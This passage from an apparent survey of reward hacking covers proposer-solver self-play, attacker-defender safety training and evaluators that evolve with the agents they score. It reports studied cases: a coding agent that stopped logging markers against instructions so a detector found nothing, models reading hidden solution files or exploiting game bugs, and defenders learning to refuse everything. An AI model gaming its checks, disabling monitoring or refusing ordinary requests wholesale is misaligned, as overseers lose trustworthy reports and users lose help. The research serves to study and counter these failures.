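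In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 percent of the rejected programs. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict filter. The same leak did almost no harm when it was there from the start, so either late leaks are more damaging or results vary considerably from run to run.

Even the strict filter did not make learning open-ended. When the proposer and solver both earned rewards based on the true output, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly while it practised on stored problems, and hardly at all after step 440. In the strict version without these rewards, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems entered the training pool late in the run.

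### Difficult problems that teach nothing

A problem can have one definite answer and still be useless as practice. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. They tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems with a 7-billion-parameter model. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related and supposedly easier one for it to practise on.

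Lean checked every proof, so the solver could not earn a reward for a false one. The proposer's reward was easier to game. It was 1 minus the solver's success rate, with no reward for problems that the solver never solved or that were among the easiest 30 percent. The proposer earned 0.875 for a problem that the solver solved in one of eight attempts, whether or not the problem helped the solver prove the original theorem.

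Over a long run, the proposer learned to write cluttered statements. More than 80 percent of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives, such as "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems. The conclusions of the proposer's theorems grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver received many more problems of suitable difficulty than it otherwise would have, but proved fewer of the original theorems.

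Bailey and colleagues countered this by adding a third role, the Guide, played by another copy of the starting model. The Guide scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to the unproved theorem, and the proposer earns the problem's difficulty reward multiplied by that score. A cluttered problem with a difficulty reward of 0.875 and a Guide score of 0.2 earns 0.175, while a clear one with a difficulty reward of 0.625 and a Guide score of 0.9 earns about 0.56.

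With the Guide, the new problems stayed about as short and simple as the originals. Based on curves fitted to the results, the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. The proposer's blatant gaming therefore lowered the solver's predicted limit by only 1.6 points, a little more than the 1.1 points by which the fitted limits varied when the researchers dropped some of the data.

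The benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning was larger, at about 7 percent in the predicted limit. The guided system proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary method never proved, although it had made twice as many attempts. When the proposer wrote problems without seeing the unproved theorems and without the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

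Bailey and colleagues found flaws in the proposer's problems during a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws, so the Guide did not come from the changing environment. They kept the Guide fixed during training and expect that harder problems will require one that also learns.

### Questions from outside documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, to try to prevent collapse. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from that passage. The solver, which is the same model, has to answer without seeing the document.

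Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop has two weaknesses. Errors in the model's questions and answers accumulate as it trains on them, and a proposer with only the solver's knowledge soon runs out of challenging questions. Documents address both weaknesses because they contain facts that the model did not generate and may not have learned.

In SPICE, the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is correct in half of its attempts. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose from 35.8 to 44.9. Three other models also improved, and all four did better with SPICE than with R-Zero or Absolute Zero.

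To see how each role had changed, the researchers tested later versions of one against an early version of the other. On the early proposer's questions, the early solver answered 55 percent correctly and the late solver 85 percent. On the late proposer's questions, the early solver answered only 35 percent correctly. The late solver's higher score is better evidence of progress than the early solver's lower one, because a proposer can lower the success rate by writing either harder questions or flawed ones.

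SPICE can still produce flawed questions. Its validity check covers only a question's format, so a proposer that misreads a passage can supply a wrong answer. The outside benchmarks show that such errors did not prevent learning, but they do not measure how often the proposer earned rewards for bad questions.

### Does the proposer need to adapt?

In these systems, researchers can test fairly directly whether adapting the tasks helps, because they can train the solver and leave the proposer untrained. In Absolute Zero, training both roles gave an average score of 46.8, compared with 45.4 for training only the solver. In R-Zero, training the proposer raised mathematics scores by 1.5 to 4.9 points across four models. SPICE's solver improved more slowly with an untrained proposer, and it did worse with a fixed proposer that was a much larger model.

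In the theorem-proving experiment, a frozen proposer did better than no proposer, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write. The frozen proposer also did worse than the adaptive proposer without a Guide, even though the adaptive one was gaming its reward, which a frozen proposer could not learn to do.

These comparisons support the idea that changing tasks help models learn. They are much weaker evidence about specification gaming, because the researchers compared benchmark scores and did not count how often either version gamed its reward. Training the proposer makes the solver more capable, but it also adds a source of gaming, because a proposer that never trains cannot learn to game a reward.

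### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, the two roles are usually an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, and a defender, which learns to prevent them. Running code cannot show whether a sentence is harmful, so another language model typically has to judge the result. That judge can be misled in ways that the Python interpreter could not. In ACES, the puzzle generator that Dharna and colleagues describe, one model misled another by writing flattering comments about its own work.

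*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that both the attacker and the defender could game a safety score. An attacker trained only to make the scorer report unsafe answers drifted towards prompts whose answers scored as unsafe but had little to do with the request it was supposed to test. In Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that searches for a wide variety of attacks, searches also came to fool the scorer.

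A defender trained only on harmful requests could learn to refuse everything. The scorer would rate it as perfectly safe, but it would be useless for ordinary questions. The attacker has no incentive to ask harmless questions that would penalize this behavior, because it gets no reward when the defender answers them well.

Zhang and colleagues changed both rewards. The attacker earns a reward only if its prompt stays close in meaning to the original request. The defender also trains on harmless mathematics questions, for which it earns a reward only if the protected model answers correctly. Both changes reward something the designers wanted but had left out of the original rewards.

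The finished system, EvoSafety, blocked 99.61 percent of attacks in one mode. However, the model that judged these tests had also supplied the rewards during training, so the figure is not an independent measure of safety. Separate tests of mathematics and general knowledge are better evidence that the system had not just learned to refuse.

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender, a method they call Safety Self-Play. An outside judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1. The system also stores failed attacks and failed defences for further training.

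The table gives the average success rate of six standard attacks on one of the four models they tested.

| Defence of Qwen2.5-7B | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 77.7% |
| MART, which also trains an attacker alongside the model | 12.9% |
| CircuitBreakers, which does not | 8.0% |
| ACE-Safety | 3.5% |
| Safety Self-Play | 2.0% |

Safety Self-Play did best on this model, but the comparison doesn't show how much the adapting attacker contributed, because the defences differ in many other ways. MART also had an adapting attacker, and it did worse than CircuitBreakers. A cleaner experiment would give two copies of the same defender equal amounts of training, one against a frozen attacker and the other against an adapting attacker, then test both on new attacks and harmless requests. Testing on harmless requests matters because Safety Self-Play gives the maximum reward for refusing.

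### More to explore and more to exploit

Supporters of open-ended training want environments with many objects, tools and possible actions, but each addition can create a new way to score without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by adding a simulated file system to 21 text-based games, hiding opportunities to cheat among its files, and automatically recording whenever a model used one.

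Some games had a file containing the solution, and others had a bug that models could find by reading the source code. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the bug let a model place a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on three-game series and counted a series as hacked if the model cheated at least once. Averaged over the four kinds of opportunity to cheat, the hacking rate was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in 34.8 percent of series but tampered with what an opponent saw in 3.8 percent. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them.

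Some of these cases are ambiguous because the standard instructions gave the rules of the game but did not say whether the model could read other files. A model might have opened one just to explore. Roth and colleagues reply that some models' written reasoning acknowledged the rules before the models broke them, and that models that cheated once almost always cheated again.

The experiment did not vary how rich the environment was while keeping everything else the same. These hacks would have been impossible without the file system, so the result shows that models use opportunities when they have them. A larger environment can also make any one exploit harder to find. Roth and colleagues made the hack harder by burying the solution file deeper among decoy folders and by encrypting it, and models hacked less.

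Their results on difficulty are more worrying for proposer-solver training. In Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, most models cheated more often as the legitimate task got harder. A proposer rewarded for making tasks difficult would keep giving the solver harder tasks, the kind on which cheating was most common. The models played these games without training on them, so it remains to be tested whether a solver in such a loop would learn to cheat more as its problems got harder.

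## Evaluators that change along with the agents they score

Most proposer-solver systems change the problems but keep the same scoring rules. Some newer systems also revise the evaluator, so that an agent that finds a flaw in the scoring cannot rely on it remaining. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, shows why researchers wanted evaluators that change.

### A fixed check in an open-ended search

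A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The search starts with one coding agent, a program built around a language model whose weights never change. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The system scores the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

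Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The search is open-ended in that it keeps weak agents in the archive, where they may later produce strong descendants. The benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed.

In a separate run, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context was very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its results. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn 1 point for avoiding such imitations and then another for using tools every time it called the model, and its score was averaged over three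 tasks.

One agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried various remedies, such as deleting reports of tool calls that never happened. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Against explicit instructions, it had stopped logging the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained.

An agent that had gamed a fixed check therefore got the top score in an open-ended search. The archive still held the honest agent, but the search had no way to identify it as the better one. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents. Hiding the code does seem to help, since they found that gaming was more frequent when it was visible.

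### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to evaluators. Each entry in their archive contains agents that do a task, agents that judge the results, and an agent that edits the code of both. The search works as follows:

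1. **Freezing.** The search is divided into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges the output of every agent that needs a judge.
2. **Challenging.** The search also produces rival evaluators and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known verdicts. Paper reviewers have to match real decisions to accept or reject papers, and proof graders have to match human marks. In the main coding experiment, code reviewers have to tell patches (changes to a program) that passed the benchmark's tests from patches that failed.
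3. **Replacement.** At the end of the epoch, the best challenger takes over if it beats the current evaluator. Ties go to the current one.
4. **Erasure.** The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps other scores, such as test results, and re-scores old agents only when the search returns to them.
5. **The adversarial pool.** In some experiments, the outputs that the old evaluator had accepted go into a pool. Later evaluators earn credit for rejecting them.

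The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate, which makes it harder for a challenger to take over by luck. If an evaluator gets S cases right and F wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. A reviewer that is right in 8 of 10 cases scores 0.53, while one that is right in 75 of 100 scores 0.67 and would win.

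Erasing outdated scores keeps agents from benefiting from an evaluator that is no longer trusted. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 9 of one writer's 10 papers, and its stricter successor accepted 5 of another writer's 10. Without erasure, the first writer would look better even if it was worse. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, outdated scores accumulated and replacements eventually stopped.

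With a pool, half of an evaluator's score comes from accepting good anchor cases, a quarter from rejecting bad anchor cases and a quarter from rejecting the cases in the pool. A reviewer that gets 90 percent of both kinds of anchor case right but rejects only 20 percent of the pool scores 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.725. Another reviewer that accepts 80 percent of the good anchor cases, rejects 90 percent of the bad ones and rejects 80 percent of the pool scores 0.825, so it ranks higher despite being less accurate on the anchor cases. This makes sense if the old evaluator was wrong to accept the cases in the pool, but the procedure doesn't check that, so a good paper in the pool still counts as one to reject.

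### A better coder with an uninformative reviewer

The main coding experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison system, HGM-H, runs a similar search with fixed evaluation. Both systems scored their coders with the benchmark's tests, and the Red Queen system added an evolving reviewer that judged every patch. With the model at low reasoning effort, the Red Queen system's best coder passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, and HGM-H's best coder passed 75.0 percent.

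There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the difference is 23 passes against 21. The Red Queen search also processed more tokens before it produced its winner, 587 million against 429 million. More computation doesn't fully explain the result, since HGM-H continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better coder. But HGM-H had no code reviewer, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of adding a reviewer from the benefit of letting it change.

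The reviewer's judgments probably contributed little to the gain. The search replaced the reviewer 11 times, three of them before the winning coder appeared. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 percent of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the search almost no signal. The gain more likely came from shared code. Of the accepted changes to the agents' code, 83 percent affected code that the coder and reviewer shared, or both roles, so attempts to improve the reviewer could also improve the coder.

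The final reviewer was much stricter, accepting 21 percent of failing patches but also only 35 percent of passing ones. The pool may partly explain this. Between 87 and 97 percent of the patches each earlier reviewer accepted had passed the tests. If all the accepted patches went into the pool, as the method specifies, later reviewers earned credit for rejecting mostly correct work.

### Papers and proofs judged by other models

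No automatic test can determine whether a scientific paper is good, so an evolving evaluator could be more useful there. Iacob and colleagues had four model reviewers judge 100 papers from each of two writers. The searches that found these writers used similar numbers of tokens (42.5 million and 44.6 million).

| Reviewer | HGM-H writer's papers accepted | Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
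| Sakana, a reviewer with a hand-written prompt | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer evolved by HGM-H | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer evolved by the Red Queen system | 10% | 29% |
| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The result holds without the judge that came from the same system as the winning writer, with means of 25.7 and 42.0 percent. The choice of fixed evaluator is a bigger problem. HGM-H's writer evolved under the Sakana reviewer, which accepted only 1 percent of its final papers, so the writer had hardly learned to satisfy its evaluator, let alone game it. The comparison shows that a changing reviewer was a better guide than this fixed one, which matched human decisions on only 63 percent of papers. A fairer test would use a good reviewer and keep it fixed from the start.

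Iacob and colleagues also found signs that model reviewers favour machine-written work. The reviewer evolved by HGM-H accepted 45 percent of human-written papers and between 64 and 86 percent of machine-written ones, depending on the writer. The Red Queen reviewer selected with the adversarial pool accepted 32 percent of human-written papers and about 30 percent of those by Red Queen writers. However, it was less accurate on human-written papers, at 80 percent, compared with 84 percent for the system's best earlier reviewers and 88 percent for HGM-H's reviewer.

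Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human expert read the machine-written ones. The lack of expert readings also makes the most suggestive result about gaming ambiguous. In a smaller experiment with the reviewer fixed throughout, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although people had accepted only half of the human-written papers in the data. The writer may have learned to exploit this reviewer's weaknesses, or its papers may have improved. With reviewer replacements, the writer's own reviewer still accepted about 90 percent of its papers.

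For proofs, three model graders marked each prover's answers to 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The first Red Queen prover and HGM-H's both averaged 3.73. After a longer search, a later Red Queen prover averaged 4.33. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, this prover averaged 4.03, compared with 3.60 for HGM-H's and 4.08 for a hand-designed prover. The standard errors were about 0.4, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

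The Red Queen system's own grader gave the later prover full marks on 12 problems, while the other two graders gave it full marks on 8 and 9. All three gave the hand-designed prover full marks on 11. This pattern would be expected if the evolving prover had learned to exploit its own grader. However, that grader also agreed best with human marks on a separate set of proofs, so its extra full marks may have been correct. Human marks on these proofs would show whether they were.

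### Frozen and updated reward models

A reward model is a neural network trained to score another model's answers. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) more directly compared a frozen reward model with one that keeps learning. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The reward model scored each answer between 0 and 1, using the problem and a reference answer.

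With the reward model frozen, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at about step 120, while accuracy on MATH500, a separate test, fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58 percent. The reward therefore exceeded accuracy by nearly 0.5 with the frozen model, but did not exceed it with the updated one. These comparisons are approximate because the rewards and accuracies come from different problems.

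The final results on five mathematics benchmarks show how much damage the gaming did.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy, Qwen | Average accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Fixed rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives 38.9 percent for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

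The updates relied on the rule-based checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. When the checker marks an answer correct, it is right 96 percent of the time, but it recognises only 63 percent of correct answers because it misses those in unusual formats. At each step, Hong and colleagues took an answer the checker had accepted and had a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result. After the checker confirmed that the rewritten answer was wrong, they trained the reward model to score the original higher.

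This is strong evidence that updating a reward model can stop gaming. But the fixed checker did not collapse either, and it came within about half a point of the updated model. The updates kept tying a flexible but gameable evaluator to a rigid checker that was hard to game. They may not stop gaming in essays or advice, where no such checker exists.

The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers started at about 89 percent and stayed close to 90 percent throughout the updates. Yet only the frozen version led to collapse. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model can game it, because training can concentrate on the few kinds of answer the evaluator gets wrong.

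Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses reward models where no checker is available. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. In the iterated version, people compare the newly trained language model's answers and the process repeats. For example, if the language model has learned that long answers score well, people can reject its padded answers, and the next reward model can learn from those rejections.

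Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. To make the experiment repeatable, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. The reward models used in training had only 70 million or 160 million. They could then compare each model's training score with its gold score.

The gap between the two scores narrowed over the rounds, so retraining reduced gaming. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth with every method. Training each new reward model on the combined preference data from every round worked best. Using only some of the old data reduced this benefit, much as an evolving population can lose the ability to beat old opponents. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was safer than continuing from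 its latest version, because models that continued often failed to recover from early gaming.

The gold score also comes from a model, so it can be wrong. If the large and small reward models both score confident answers too highly, the measured gap will be zero even though a human reader would still see a problem. The experiment is good evidence about how well fresh labels correct a proxy, provided that the labels are right.

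### Coders and the models that write their tests

Tests are the usual evaluator in programming. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CURE, in which one language model learns both to solve programming tasks and to write tests for them. For each task, the model writes several solutions and several tests, and the system runs every solution against every test.

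Each task comes with trusted tests, and a solution's reward is the number of them it passes. Solutions that pass all of them count as correct. If every correct solution passes a generated test, the test earns one point for each wrong solution it catches. If the test fails a correct solution, it loses one point for each wrong solution it lets through. For example, with five correct solutions and three wrong ones, a test that passes all the correct ones and catches two of the wrong ones earns 2. A test that fails a correct solution and lets one wrong solution through earns −1.

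CURE's coder and tester learn together, but the coder is never rewarded for passing the generated tests, so it gains nothing by writing easy tests for itself. According to *RM -RF* (2026), CURE's models notably outperformed others of similar size, and the tests they learned to write also helped to choose between solutions after training. These results show gains in skill, but they don't show what would happen if the coder's reward had to come from the generated tests.

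UTRL, another system that *RM -RF* describes, comes closer to that. It trains two models against each other. One learns to write tests that catch the other's bugs, and the other learns to pass those tests. A small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. This kind of contest still needs some check on the tests. If the tester were rewarded only for making code fail, it could write a test that requires a sorting program to return its list unsorted, which every correct program would fail.

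### Graders that revise their own instructions

Two 2026 systems are designed to improve an evaluator with few or no labels. Both rewrite the models' instructions but leave the weights unchanged. In *DUET*, by Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), a solver does office and customer-service tasks, and a grader gives each result a score and a critique. After each batch of tasks, another agent reads the results and revises the instructions for the grader or the solver, alternating between the two.

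The table shows the solver's scores on four benchmarks and how often the grader ranked the better of two outputs higher, counting ties as half.

| Benchmark | Solver before | Best rival method with a fixed initial grader | DUET | DUET with a fixed reference evaluator | DUET grader, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 67.9 → 75.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 88.7 → 89.3 |
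| GDPval | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 68.4 → 78.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 71.9 → 72.8 |

DUET did better than rival methods that use a fixed grader, but it also picks tasks and makes revisions differently. A fairer comparison is with a version of DUET that used each benchmark's own evaluator unchanged. DUET did better than that version on two benchmarks, worse on one and equally well on the fourth. Its grader, which started with empty instructions, thus became about as useful as a purpose-built fixed one.

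The solver sometimes improved without a better grader. When Gao and colleagues took tasks in a fixed order instead of favouring those whose scores had recently changed, the finance solver still reached 95.9, even though its grader's agreement with the reference was only 62.7 percent, lower than at the start. Some of the solver's progress must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the updating agent, which could inspect the solver's work directly and search the web for good practice.

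*Verify by Doing*, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea within a single task. An Actor attempts the task, and an Evaluator uses tools to check what it did, for instance by opening a workbook and recalculating the totals. The system then proposes changes to either agent's instructions. It adopts a new Evaluator only if a fixed reviewer prefers its findings to the current Evaluator's on the same outputs, regardless of which report it reads first. It adopts a new Actor only if that Actor's latest output wins two comparisons.

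On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, this method passed 37.0 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single attempt. It passed 35.4 percent with the Evaluator's instructions frozen, and 34.3 percent when the Evaluator could revise its instructions but could not make new inspections. The order was the same on two other benchmarks, although the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Inspecting what the Actor had done seems to have mattered at least as much as changing the Evaluator.

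Lin and colleagues also counted how often their system adopted changes that made the Actor worse. They compared the benchmark's partial-credit scores, which the system never saw, for each new output and the output it was competing against. The system rejected 89.3 percent of the harmful changes, but about 22 percent of the changes it adopted, excluding ties, had lowered the score. Some of these were probably mistakes rather than gaming. In one case, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an output that failed. Still, the comparison directly measures how often an agent could gain approval while doing worse.

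### What happens without an anchor

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator can also change for the worse by coming to share blind spots with the model it scores. The survey traces these blind spots to evaluators compressing many qualities into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same mark. A grader that learns only from faults that it or the solver notices will not learn to catch a fault that both miss. Their agreement may then increase while the work does not improve, as happened when Pu and colleagues removed the filter from their self-agreeing solvers.

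An outside anchor breaks this circle by supplying verdicts that neither party produced. The systems differ greatly in how much they depend on one.

| System | What changes | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The reviewer or grader, between epochs | Human decisions and marks, or test results |
| Cooper | The reward model, at every step | Reference answers and a rule-based checker |
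| Iterated human feedback | The reward model, in every round | New preference labels |
| CURE | The model that writes tests | Trusted tests for each task |
| DUET | The grader's instructions | Labels used only to choose the best version and decide when to stop |
| Verify by Doing | The Evaluator's instructions | None |

Lin and colleagues tested an adaptation of the Red Queen system that replaced the labelled anchor with observations from the task. On AutomationBench, it passed 33.7 percent of tasks, compared with 31.8 percent for a version of HGM that also had no labels. On a set of banking tasks, both passed 41.2 percent. The evolving evaluator did not cause a collapse, but most of its advantage disappeared. The adaptation also restarted for each task and ran for only three rounds, so the test does not isolate the effect of removing the anchor.

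Gao and colleagues report that DUET did about as well when they fixed the length of training and used no labels. Together with *Verify by Doing*, this shows that evaluators can improve without labelled examples, at least for a short time. In both systems the evaluator could open files or query the environment, which gave it evidence beyond the solver's own account. Such evidence is weaker than a known verdict, since the evaluator can misread it, but stronger than self-agreement, which relies only on other answers.

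Correct feedback was still better where it was available. A search that used AutomationBench's own scores as a fixed evaluator passed 42.6 percent of tasks, and 56.4 percent on the banking tasks, compared with 37.0 and 49.5 percent for *Verify by Doing*. This search had an unfair advantage because it could see the scores for the same tasks it was tested on, so its results are best treated as an upper limit. They still suggest that an evaluator's accuracy matters more than whether it changes.

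An anchor protects evaluators only on the cases it covers. Iacob and colleagues note that evaluators can drift if the anchor is biased, and that even a good anchor confines them to its own standards. Their paper-reviewing evaluators learned from decisions about human-written papers, which may not contain the faults typical of machine-written ones. The adversarial pool was meant to fill that gap, but its papers were labeled by a rule that any paper accepted earlier should now be rejected, and no person had read them.
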